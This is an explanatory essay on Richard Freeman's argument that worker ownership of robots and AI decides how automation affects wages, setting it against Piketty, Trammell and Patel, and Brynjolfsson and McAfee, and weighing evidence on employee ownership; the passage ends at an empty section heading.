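# Richard Freeman's robot-ownership thesis in the debate on AI, inequality and capital

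## What Freeman argued and how the argument works

Richard B. Freeman is a labour economist who holds the Herbert Ascherman Chair in Economics at Harvard University and co-directs the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School. Since 2014 he has argued that machines which replace human work can make workers richer or poorer depending on who owns the machines, and that workers should therefore own part of them.

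Freeman first made the argument in IZA World of Labor, a series of short articles by economists for policymakers. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman (2014) uses "robot" for any machine or program that is a good substitute for human work, such as an AI program or a search engine that saves a firm from hiring a research assistant. Freeman's 2015 revision, under the same title, keeps the argument and adds a few points.

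### Capital, the labour share and employee ownership

Capital means productive assets other than labour, such as machines, software and buildings, and financial claims on those assets, such as company shares. National income divides into a labour share, which workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners. The labour share falls whenever output per worker grows faster than real wages. Suppose workers start with 60% of income, productivity grows 2% a year and real wages grow 1%. After ten years the labour share is about 54%, even though real wages have risen.

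Freeman reports that the labour share fell between 1990 and 2009 in 26 of the 30 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He is cautious about the size of the fall, since even two US government agencies measure it differently. The decline worries him because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages, so a shift of income towards capital tends to widen the gap between households.

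Freeman's preferred remedy is employee ownership, which he defines broadly. In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018), he includes arrangements that give workers title to capital, sometimes with voting rights, and arrangements that give them only some of the income from it.

| Form | What the worker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee trust | A share in the benefits of a trust that holds the firm | John Lewis, UK |
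| Worker cooperative | Part ownership and a vote | Mondragon, Spain |
| Employee Stock Ownership Plan (ESOP) | An interest in a tax-favoured trust that holds company shares and pays out at retirement | Common in the US |
| Employee stock purchase plan | Company shares bought at a reduced price | Favoured by UK tax law |
| Stock options | A right to buy shares later at a set price, with no ownership until then | Technology firms |
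| Profit-sharing and gain-sharing | A bonus tied to profits, or to a target such as lower costs, without title to capital | Profit-sharing is compulsory in France |

### Why work survives and good pay may not

Freeman begins with the fear that machines will cause mass unemployment, which he thinks economists are right to doubt. People expected this in the 1930s, the early 1960s and the 1990s, and each time employment recovered with the economy. More recently, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee warned in *Race Against the Machine* that digital technology was disrupting the job market on a new scale, and one estimate put 47% of US employment at risk of computerisation.

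The usual reason for expecting the same again is comparative advantage, the principle that people keep the work at which machines have the smallest advantage. In a 2016 essay for Harvard Magazine, Freeman imagines a robot that is twice as efficient as a person at driving and 50% more efficient at picking blueberries. If a person can drive 10 trips or pick 10 kilos in a shift, the robot can drive 20 trips or pick 15 kilos. Each kilo the robot picks means one and a third fewer trips, while each kilo the person picks means one fewer. So it makes sense for the robot to drive and the person to pick, even though the robot is better at both.

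But a grower has no reason to pay a person more to pick a kilo than a robot would cost, so the most a picker can expect to earn per kilo falls as robots get cheaper. Freeman added a version of this point in the 2015 revision, where he calls it an "iron law": the better machines can do what people do, the more they lower the pay of people in competing tasks.

Economics has an answer to this as well, and Freeman takes it seriously. It comes from Herbert Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) goes through the algebra. Simon imagines an economy with a single good, which people either consume or save, and whatever they save serves as capital. In equilibrium the cost of producing a unit equals its price:

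w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, a is the labour required per unit, b is the capital required per unit and r is the interest rate.

Suppose $100 of output takes 2 hours of work and $40 of capital, and interest is 10%. Capital costs $44 with interest, which leaves $56 for labour, or $28 an hour. If a new method cuts the work to 1.6 hours, capital still costs $44, and firms compete for workers until the wage reaches $35 an hour, when 1.6 hours cost $56. If the method instead cuts the capital to $30, capital costs $33, which leaves $67 for 2 hours of work, or $33.50 an hour. Workers get the entire gain in both cases because savers will supply any amount of capital at 10%, while the number of workers is fixed.

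Freeman argues that labour gains as long as its supply is less elastic than capital's, meaning that it responds less strongly to price. He thinks the historical record fits this. The real return to capital has stayed roughly constant over the long run, while wages have risen and the stock of capital has grown massively relative to the workforce.

Simon did see one way for technology to lower wages. Suppose a method halves the work to 1 hour but needs $60 of capital. At 10% interest, the wage rises to $34. But if there are too few savings to supply that capital, firms bid up the interest rate, and at 25% the wage is $25, less than workers earned before the invention.

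Economists still disagree about that condition. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, reach Simon's conclusion in a more general model. They find that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which the data support, and that new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, allow capital supply to be less than perfectly elastic. In their model, automation raises the return to wealth and can leave wages stagnant.

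In 2014 Freeman accepted Simon's reasoning but objected that it left out two things. The first is that workers differ. Simon's model has a single wage, but the average wage can rise while the wages of welders or translators fall. Labour economists had tried to explain such differences with "skill-biased technical change", the idea that technology raises the demand for skilled workers faster than their supply grows. Freeman thinks this explains some of the facts. But rich countries have access to the same technology and very different levels of inequality, which suggests that unions and welfare states also matter. Machines had also begun to compete with professionals.

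Simon also ignored who owns the machines. His equation gives the total that capital earns but doesn't show whether that money goes to a few families or to everyone.

By 2018 Freeman had a more damaging objection. A machine that substitutes perfectly for a person is in effect another worker, so building more of them adds to the supply of labour and lowers wages. Simon's result depends on labour being the scarce input, and cheap replacements would end that scarcity. Thomas Malthus feared that population growth would keep wages at subsistence. In Freeman's version, a growing number of robots, owned by someone other than the workers, holds wages down.

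### The replacement robot

Freeman's case for ownership rests on a thought experiment about a machine that can do your job and earn what you earn. If you own the machine, you keep your income and gain free time, but if someone else owns it, they collect what you used to earn and you have to look for new work at lower pay.

Freeman gives no figures, but a hypothetical example illustrates the argument. A machine replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year, and the worker finds another job at $30,000. The machine earns $50,000 a year after costs. The worker's income is now $80,000 with full ownership of the machine and $30,000 with none. A 40% share pays $20,000, which brings the worker back to $50,000. The combined income from the new job and the machine is $80,000 in all three cases, and ownership determines only how much of it goes to the worker. The share a worker needs to be no worse off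 is the loss of pay divided by the machine's net income.

This assumes that the machine keeps earning the old wage and that it costs nothing to buy. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with Freeman's expectation that robots will keep getting cheaper. If competitors install the same machine and its net income drops to $25,000, the worker needs to own 80% of it to break even. If its income drops below $20,000, even owning all of it is not enough. Lower prices would benefit customers, including the displaced worker, but not necessarily by enough to make up the difference. If the machine has to be bought, a worker who borrows to pay for a 40% share must cover the interest out of the $20,000 it brings in, and a worker with no savings or credit cannot buy a share at all.

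Freeman gave the example of a college that replaces its calculus lecturer with a massive open online course, a set of recorded lectures that costs almost nothing to copy. The lecturer benefits directly only if they own rights to the technology or shares in the firm that made the video.

### The three laws and the evidence for them

Freeman later condensed the argument into "three laws of robo-economics", after Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In their 2018 form they run roughly as follows:

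1. Robots will become better substitutes for human workers over time.
2. Technology will make these substitutes cheaper, which will drive down wages where robots and people compete.
3. The effect of AI and robots on incomes depends on who owns them.

The first law is a claim about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour in production. When it is above 1, a growing stock of capital takes a growing share of income. Freeman connects it to jobs with a standard formula, in which the elasticity of demand for labour is

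a × η + (1 − a) × σ

where a is now labour's share of costs, η is how strongly customers respond to the price of the product and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Let labour be 60% of costs and η be 1. If σ rises from 0.5 to 2, the elasticity of labour demand goes from 0.8 to 1.4. A 10% rise in wages would then cut employment by about 14%, where it used to cut it by about 8%.

Freeman could cite robot prices as evidence for the second law. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had estimated that industrial robots cost about half as much in 2005 as in 1990, and about a fifth as much after adjusting for quality.

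Freeman took a while to settle on the wording of the third law. *The Future of Work*, an undated essay, states that wages will fall in occupations undergoing robotisation. *What You Gonna Do When the Robot Does the Job Better*, which he wrote in the week in 2016 when Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, states that robots' share of income will increase. The Harvard Magazine essay of the same year predicts that income will increasingly come from ownership of robots and other capital. All three are forecasts that data could prove wrong. The 2018 wording is much harder to disprove, because it would remain true even if the capital share never rose again. It is also less informative, because the size of the problem now depends entirely on the first two laws.

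The evidence Freeman had in 2018 came mostly from factories. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States that were more and less exposed to industrial robots. They estimated in 2017 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. The published version (2020) gives 0.2 points and 0.42%. A fall of 0.2 points means about 200 fewer jobs in a place with 100,000 people.

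Studies of other countries found different results. As Freeman summarises it, a 2017 study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues linked robots to lower wages but found no clear effect on total employment. German firms tended to keep their existing workers and hire fewer new ones, so the harm fell on young people. Graetz and Michaels, who studied industries in 17 countries, found that robots were associated with faster growth in productivity and wages. Low-skilled workers lost some hours, but overall employment did not change. Freeman noted the conflicting findings on wages and left them for others to resolve. He also pointed out that manufacturing, where most industrial robots are, employed less than 9% of the US non-farm workforce.

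These studies bear on the first two laws because they compare places and industries by how many robots they had. Testing the third law would require comparing them by who owned the robots.

Freeman used a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues to judge how soon the effects might spread to other work. In it, 352 machine-learning researchers, about a fifth of those invited, estimated when machines would do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates included 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and 2053 for surgery. The median was 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 120 years for the automation of all jobs. Those two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 75-year gap suggests that the researchers had no firm view. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because chatbots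 were already writing passable school essays by the end of 2022.

Research has since turned from factory robots to AI software. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts uneven effects across the labour market and argues for targeted policies over sweeping ones. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank close to the labour movement, doubts that technology is the main problem. Its *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes sluggish wage growth to policy decisions that shifted power from typical workers to employers. On that view, workers might still benefit from owning shares, but stronger bargaining rights would come first.

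### How the remedy changed

In 2014 Freeman wrote that there was "only one solution", which was for "you, me, all of us" to own a substantial part of the machines that compete with us. He included ownership through pension funds and mutual funds, but singled out employee ownership because firms that give workers a stake tend to perform better.

The word "only" rests on a political judgement. In the example above, a tax that moved $20,000 a year from the machine's owner to the displaced worker would restore the worker's income just as well as a 40% share. Freeman knew that governments could redistribute and that unions could bargain for part of the gains. He set both aside because unions had weakened, and tight budgets and ageing populations limited the welfare state. This is a reasonable reading of the early 2010s, but spreading ownership on a large scale would also need government help.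 The measures he proposes, such as tax breaks and preference in public contracts, would have to win approval under the same political conditions.

By 2018 Freeman no longer thought employee ownership was enough. He estimated that extending profit-sharing and share ownership to more workers might add about 5% to median income, which would not make up for stagnant or falling wages if AI developed even half as far as the surveyed researchers expected. He therefore also called for workers and citizens to own capital across the whole economy, through pension funds, mutual funds and state-owned investment funds. *Employee and Citizen Ownership of Business Capital* (Freeman 2018), a companion chapter, also proposes both kinds of ownership. Freeman wanted to act soon because firms still needed people to put the new machines to work. Later they might not, and by then income could be more concentrated.

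In an October 2024 interview, Freeman updated the slogan to "Who owns the AI and robots rules the world." Yan and Freeman (2024), in *Digital Capital, the Transformation of the Working Class*, also record a milder view of unions, which he now described as a workable alternative to ownership, though not as good. He still considered partial worker ownership the best solution and wanted governments to favour worker-owned firms at the margin, for instance when two bids for a contract are about equal. He said that worker-owned firms seemed to do well but were relatively few. He could not prove that the model would work across an economy, because workers have never owned most of the capital in any country.

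## Piketty, Brynjolfsson and McAfee on where the gains go

Freeman published his thesis in 2014, the year the English translation of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* became a bestseller. Piketty, a French economist, also traces inequality to the ownership of capital, but his argument does not depend on robots. Brynjolfsson and McAfee start from technology, as Freeman does, and expect much of the gain to go to people with rare skills or ideas.

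### Piketty's model

Piketty begins with an identity that holds in any economy:

capital share = r × K/Y

Here r is the average rate of return on capital and K/Y is the capital-to-income ratio, the value of all capital divided by a year's national income. If capital is worth six years of income and returns 5% a year, its owners receive 30% of income.

Piketty's best-known claim is that r, the rate of return on capital, usually exceeds g, the growth rate of the economy. If a family earns 5% a year on its fortune and spends a fifth of that, the fortune grows 4% a year. In an economy growing 1.5% a year, the fortune doubles relative to national income in about 30 years. Rich families also save more and earn better returns, partly because they can afford better advice. Piketty's evidence on returns includes US university endowments, the largest of which earned the most between 1980 and 2010 in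 percentage terms.

Growing fortunes do not automatically raise the capital share, because the return tends to fall as capital accumulates. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, s. If s is constant and capital earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then r = a × (K/Y)^(−1/s), and multiplying by K/Y gives

capital share = a × (K/Y)^((s − 1)/s)

where a is the capital share when K/Y, measured as an index, equals 1. Let a be 0.3 and let K/Y double from 1 to 2. If s is 0.7, the return falls by 63% and the capital share drops from 30% to about 22%. If s is 1.5, the return falls by only 37% and the capital share rises to about 38%. At exactly 1, the return halves and the share stays at 30%.

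Piketty put the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at roughly 1.3 to 1.6, so in his account accumulation by the rich raises capital's share of income and widens inequality. He proposes a progressive annual tax on wealth, ideally a global one. One schedule he suggested would exempt the first €1 million, then tax wealth between €1 million and €5 million at 1% and wealth above that at 2%.

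### Rognlie's objection and the evidence on substitution

Matthew Rognlie, then a graduate student at MIT, objected in 2014 that Piketty had the elasticity wrong, partly because of depreciation. Piketty measures income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital, but most estimates of the elasticity refer to output before that subtraction.

Subtracting depreciation can reverse the result. Suppose $300 of capital helps to produce $100 of output a year and its owners receive $36. If capital loses 5% of its value a year, replacement costs $15, which leaves owners with $21 of a net income of $85, or about 25%. If the capital doubles and s is about 1.3, output rises to $130 and owners receive $52, so their share of gross output rises from 36% to 40%. But replacement now costs $30, which leaves owners with $22 of a net income of $100, so their share of net income falls to 22%.

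Rognlie's other point is about housing, which Piketty counts as capital although houses do not replace workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that when Rognlie leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, the capital stock and the capital share in twentieth-century Britain and France move in opposite directions. This is what should happen if s is below 1.

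Most other evidence supports Rognlie. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined, although the second figure is too imprecise to rule out 1.

In *The Specter that is Haunting Capitalism*, a talk he gave in Stockholm in September 2014, Freeman listed Piketty's gap between the return on capital and economic growth among the available explanations for rising inequality, then gave his own. He argued that the entry of China and India into the world market, together with the collapse of Soviet communism, had roughly doubled the global labour force and so reduced the amount of capital per worker. When capital becomes scarce relative to labour, its return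 rises and wages come under pressure.

This account fits the evidence better than Piketty's does. A fall in capital per worker raises the capital share if s is below 1 and lowers it if s is above 1. But Freeman predicts in his first law that robots will become ever better substitutes for people, which means s will rise. His explanation of the past therefore works best with a low elasticity, while his forecast requires a high one, so the two are consistent only if the technology changes.

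Freeman also doubted the tax remedy. In the Stockholm talk he pointed out that Henry George, the nineteenth-century American reformer, had proposed taxing land, which cannot move, whereas modern capital can move. He preferred to raise workers' ownership of capital and their income from it. In *Workers Ownership and Profit-Sharing in a New Capitalist Model?*, a report for the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, Freeman (2015) calls a larger worker share of capital income necessary to stop inequality from rising, but not a complete solution.

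### Was Piketty right about the future?

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands, so accumulating capital has lowered its returns and raised wages. Once robots can do the work, that correction stops. Capital can keep growing without running short of labour, and its share of income approaches 100%.

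They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice, richer and poorer people own different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold around half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and robots do little to make an ordinary house more productive. Company shares are more likely to benefit, but few people own many shares.

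| US households, by wealth | Share of household-owned public company stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About $1 of every $100 in dividends paid on these shares therefore goes to the poorer half of the country. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares.

Even people who hold shares may miss much of the growth. Private firms, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the shift mainly to intangible assets such as software and research, which outsiders find hard to value. Founders, early employees and large investors collect the gains while such a firm is young. This is a problem for Freeman's wider plan, because ordinary pension and mutual funds mostly buy public shares. Employee ownership extends to private firms but benefits only their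 own workers, and a fully automated firm would have no employees to give shares to.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality within bounds. The tax would have to be global because investors could otherwise put new money in low-tax countries. If capital earns 5% a year and all new investment goes to one such country, that country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour in about a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take less than a year.

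### Replies to the essay

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the capital share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, either people and machines must be perfect substitutes or capital must grow without limit. Savers add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Fast technical progress raises the return they need because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn 33%, however many already exist. If returns fall below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

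This objection weakens Freeman's argument less than Trammell and Patel's. A capital share of 70% would leave workers with 30% of income, about half their current share, which would be reason enough to want to own some of the capital.

Albrecht's other criticism is that workers would end up paying the capital tax. The numbers used earlier for Herbert Simon's model illustrate this. Producing $100 of output took 2 hours of work and $40 of capital at 10% interest, which left $28 an hour for labour. If the government takes half of all interest, savers who insist on 10% after tax need 20% before it, so capital costs $48 and the wage falls to $26. The tax raises $4 and workers lose $4, so giving them the revenue only returns them to where they started. If firms also respond by using less capital, output falls and workers lose more than the tax brings in.

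That is a serious problem while most people live on wages. It matters much less in the world that Trammell and Patel describe, where hardly any wages remain for the tax to reduce. The tax would slow growth there, which they acknowledge and accept. The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead, since spending determines how well people live. Trammell and Patel reply that this could even out after-tax income but would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with a few people.

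In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter if robots could meet every material need. He also expects new kinds of work to appear, as they did when farming went from employing 81% of Americans in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later. He argues that people will still want art, company and entertainment from other people, and will pay for them.

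But cheap goods do not help someone who has no income. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people whose labour has no value need either capital or transfers to survive. He adds that a very small tax would support everyone in such a rich economy. His main objection is that Trammell and Patel take property law for granted. If AI systems could own assets and invested better than people did, they would eventually hold most of the capital. If human governments lost control, a share certificate might be worth nothing. Freeman's remedy depends on the same assumption, because a worker's claim on a robot has value only if courts enforce it.

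None of these replies measures how much ownership matters compared with other factors. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, comes closer with a model in which households differ in skill and wealth. In the model, automation lowers total consumption when it harms exposed workers severely, makes retraining harder, wears out old capital quickly and sends its profits to few owners. It raises consumption when productivity gains are stronger, old capital lasts longer and ownership is broader. Changing only the effect on retraining also raises consumption substantially, so ownership is one of several influences on the outcome.

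### Brynjolfsson and McAfee: skills, superstars and capital

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe three divisions between winners and losers. Technology favours skilled workers over less skilled ones, "superstars" over everyone else, and owners of capital over workers. Superstars arise because a digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best one can serve an entire market while the second best earns very little. Only the third division, between owners of capital and workers, concerns ownership in Freeman's sense.

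*The Second Machine Age* (2014) develops the same diagnosis. For the near future, it recommends better schooling, more research, support for new firms, better infrastructure and more skilled immigration. For the longer term, Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider a basic income but prefer a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings and so preserves an incentive to work. They value work for the purpose and structure it gives people as well as for the pay. Broad ownership of capital, which Freeman had made the centre of his programme, appears only in a list of more speculative ideas, as a national mutual fund that would pay dividends to every citizen.

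Brynjolfsson and McAfee moved further from Freeman in "New World Order", a 2014 essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics. The three argue that digital technology makes ordinary labour and ordinary capital plentiful, which holds down the returns to both. In their view, the largest gains go to people who come up with new products and business models.

If that is right, a worker with a few shares in a warehouse full of standard robots owns the wrong kind of asset to benefit much. But innovators and owners overlap, because founders usually get rich through shares in their own companies. Freeman made a related point in *Who owns the robots rules the world* about executives, who get much of their pay as stock options and share grants. This suggests that the people with most power over their own pay choose to be owners.

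Brynjolfsson and McAfee returned to ownership in a later essay on whether machines might replace workers as they replaced horses. In the passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they recall the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and then collapsed once engines could do their work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote.

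In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that AI designed to imitate people tends to replace them, while AI that does things people cannot do makes their work more valuable. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson argues that workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power and then political influence, which leaves them unable to improve their situation. He blames excessive incentives to automate, including US taxes that are higher on wages than on income from capital.

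On this view, Freeman's first law describes a choice that policy can influence. Trammell and Patel doubt that policy could influence it for long. They argue that as long as wages keep rising, it will eventually be profitable to build a machine that fully replaces a worker.

### If robots become cheap

Freeman's second law weakens the third, because a share in a replacement robot pays less once competitors install the same machine. How much less depends on the machine's price. Suppose it costs $100,000, loses 20% of its value a year and does the work of someone who earned $50,000 a year. With interest at 10%, it costs $30,000 a year to own, so the first firm to install it makes an extra $20,000. Competitors then install it too and cut their prices until its work sells for $30,000, of which $20,000 covers wear and $10,000 is the owner's return. If the price of the machine later halves, its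 work sells for $15,000 and the return falls to $5,000. Customers then pay $35,000 less than they paid a worker for the same work.

A worker who owned this machine outright would receive a tenth of the lost wage. To replace the full $50,000 at a 10% return, the worker would need $500,000 of capital, or ten such machines.

The same reasoning applies to Freeman's example of the recorded calculus course, which colleges can copy at almost no cost. If many good courses compete, the price falls towards zero and students and colleges gain. The owner of a course makes lasting profits only if copyright or a famous lecturer keeps rivals away. According to Trammell and Patel, most of the benefit of railways likewise went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, and little went to the owners of the lines.

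Owners as a group can still do well if demand grows faster than prices fall, as an elasticity above 1 implies. Demand does not always grow that fast, and computing is an example. In a 2026 podcast, Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed with Patel why the share of the economy spent on computing had fallen even though the number of transistors had grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell attributed this to each extra unit of computation losing value as fast as it became cheaper. AI may be changing this. Patel noted that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, despite the release of better chips, because smarter models had made computing time more valuable.

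It is unclear what else might stay scarce. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Imas suggests work that people value because a person does it. In one of his experiments, people offered real money for art prints, and they offered much more for a unique print if a human had made it. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. Trammell expects people to spend most of their new wealth on automated goods that do not exist yet. He pointed out that singers' share of spending has not grown since the Middle Ages, because people kept finding new things to buy.

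Owning whatever remains scarce, such as chips, patents or a dominant company, therefore protects workers much more than owning the machines that replaced them.

### The labour share and wages in 2026

Autor and Kausik report that the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but Imas mentioned research that finds no fall once accounting methods are kept constant over time. The trend also varies by period and country. Freeman's figures showed declines in most rich countries up to 2009, but in the eleven countries that Autor and Kausik compare with the United States, the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and about 2021.

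Real wages can rise while the labour share falls, as in the earlier example of 2% productivity growth. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall caused by automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries.

That estimate is open to question, partly because it assumes competitive markets. If firms gained their larger share through market power, wages would fall. The calculation also uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the size of the effect and could reverse its sign. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that average wages can rise while some workers lose and inequality grows, and that political dangers follow if workers own little of the capital.

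Their US data end before chatbots arrived, and later job figures show little effect from AI so far. In 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was close to its record high of 2000. Imas said that any effect was hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of the labour market, apart from a possible slowdown in hiring junior software developers.

Freeman wrote in his 2016 Harvard Magazine essay that stagnant or falling pay was more to be feared than joblessness. Pay can stagnate or fall even when employment is high. For example, machines gradually took over the work of American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and Imas cites a study which found that the operators moved into other jobs, but at lower pay.

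## Whether workers can own enough at tolerable risk

Freeman expects employee ownership to cover part of its own cost, because workers who share in profits have a reason to work harder and to make sure their colleagues do too. A more productive firm can pay its workers more without taking anything from its other shareholders.

### How employee-owned firms perform

Freeman relies partly on a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, by O'Boyle and colleagues. They found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and firm performance. At that correlation, if half of all firms had employee ownership, the average one would outperform about 53% of the firms without it. The result was similar for firms that switched to employee ownership and for comparisons between different firms. In Britain, the consultancy Oxera used confidential government data in 2007 and found that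 employee ownership, mostly through share purchase plans, raised value added per worker by about 2.5%.

The newest US estimate is larger. *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, including Freeman, 2026) compares 6,200 factories in firms that had an ESOP with 37,800 in firms that did not. It estimates that adopting an ESOP between 2010 and 2015 raised output per hour by 5.6 to 6.7%, after accounting for capital, materials, unions and management practices. Where workers also received group bonuses, the estimated gain was about 13%. A 6% gain is worth having, but it happens once and equals about three years of productivity growth at 2% a year.

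Employee owners also seem to be laid off less often. In four rounds of the General Social Survey (a national survey of US adults) between 2002 and 2014, the layoff rate averaged 2.3% for workers with employee ownership and 9.9% for workers in firms without it.

Some of these differences probably existed before the workers had any shares. Bryson and Freeman acknowledge in *Shared Capitalism* that well-run firms may be more likely to offer ownership and good workers more likely to join them. The layoff figures are especially open to this doubt because they are simple averages, and better-paid people are much more likely to own shares in their employer. Following firms that switch removes lasting differences between firms, but a firm may switch just as its prospects improve. Kurtulus and colleagues therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in ESOP adoption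 unrelated to a firm's other strengths. It works only if the researchers have found such differences. They also found that $100,000 more in ESOP assets per worker goes with about 26% higher productivity, but this is harder to interpret because a productive firm's shares are worth more in the first place.

Freeman also concedes that firms that chose ownership when tax breaks were small probably had the most to gain from it. Firms that adopt it later to collect a bigger tax break would gain less. A government that spread ownership to most workers therefore could not count on a 6% gain.

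### Job and savings in the same firm

The main financial objection to employee ownership is diversification risk. If a firm fails, workers who own its shares can lose their jobs and their savings together. This happened to employees of Enron, an American energy company, when it collapsed in 2001. They had bought company shares mostly with cash contributions to their 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US workers fund from their wages.

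Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics for his theory of how to balance risk and return, worked with Freeman's frequent co-authors Joseph Blasi and Douglas Kruse to estimate the best share of a worker's wealth to hold in the employer's stock. Under standard assumptions about how much people dislike risk, it was about 8%. Holding 10 to 15% would make the worker's wealth only slightly more volatile, provided the rest was well diversified.

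Defenders of employee ownership reply that ESOPs differ from what happened at Enron because workers usually receive the shares as a grant rather than buying them. *Do Employee Share Owners Face Too Much Financial Risk?* (Kruse, Blasi and colleagues, 2019) cites research on ESOPs that US firms adopted between 1980 and 2001, which found that wages rose after small ESOPs began and held steady after large ones. Most ESOP firms also offer a separate, diversified pension. If the shares come on top of normal pay and pensions, a worker who loses them is no worse off than one who never had any. *Why Spreading Profits and Capital Ownership Is the Best Way*, by Blasi, Freeman and Kruse, recommends only plans of this kind. Freeman adds that the 15% limit may be too strict, because ESOP firms go bankrupt and lay people off less often than other firms.

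The reply about grants is convincing as long as the shares are a bonus. It is weaker once workers depend on the shares to replace lost wages, as Freeman's thesis requires, because losing them would then mean losing income the household needs.

Kruse and colleagues also used a Federal Reserve survey of family finances to measure how much employer stock people hold. In 2016, 15.3% of US families with a private-sector employee owned shares in an employer. The median holding was $6,000, or 3.1% of the family's net worth, and 19.2% of these shareholding families were above the 15% limit. The published version, by Weltmann, Castellano and colleagues, lowers the 19.2% figure to one in six.

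Most employee owners are safe, then, largely because they own very little. An earlier survey covered 40,000 employees at 14 US companies, most of which were committed to broad employee ownership. Of the employees who held company stock, 40% said it made up more than 15% of their household's wealth. If holdings that large became more widespread, many more people would face the risk.

The protection the shares give a worker also depends on which firm installs the robots. If the worker's own firm automates and its profits rise, the shares gain value as the job disappears, which is the protection Freeman has in mind. But if a competitor automates first and takes the firm's customers, the worker may lose both the job and the value of the shares.

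### How large a stake would have to be

Freeman estimated that wider sharing would raise median income by 5%, based on what workers received in 2014. That year 45% of US private-sector workers had company shares, stock options, profit-sharing or gain-sharing. Profit-sharing was worth 5% of salary to the median worker who received it, and gain-sharing 4%. The median shareholder had $10,000 of company stock, equal to 23% of salary. At a 5% annual return, that stock would earn only a little over 1% of salary a year.

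Most of the 5% therefore comes from bonuses, which stop when the job does. Only title to capital can go on paying a worker whom a machine has replaced, and the amount of capital this takes is easy to work out:

stake, in years of pay = share of pay lost ÷ annual return

To make up for a 10% pay cut, a worker needs a stake worth two years of their original pay, assuming it returns 5% a year. That is nearly nine times the median holding in 2014. In the earlier example, a machine replaces a worker earning $50,000, who then finds a job at $30,000. Making up for that 40% cut takes a stake worth eight years of the original pay, or $400,000. If the return were 10%, both stakes could be half as large.

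The 15% limit makes the case for employee ownership look even weaker. A worker who stayed within it would need total assets of more than 13 years' pay to hold two years' pay in the employer's shares. The other 85% would already bring in more than half the worker's old pay, so the worker would hardly need the employer's shares.

A better starting point is total assets of two years' pay, enough to replace the lost 10%. Within the limit, the worker could then keep about 0.3 years' pay in the employer's shares, which would bring in 1.5% of pay. The remaining 8.5% would have to come from other investments. In 2014 the median shareholder held employer shares worth 23% of salary, already close to that safe amount, so most of these workers mainly lacked capital outside their own firm.

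### Who pays for the shares

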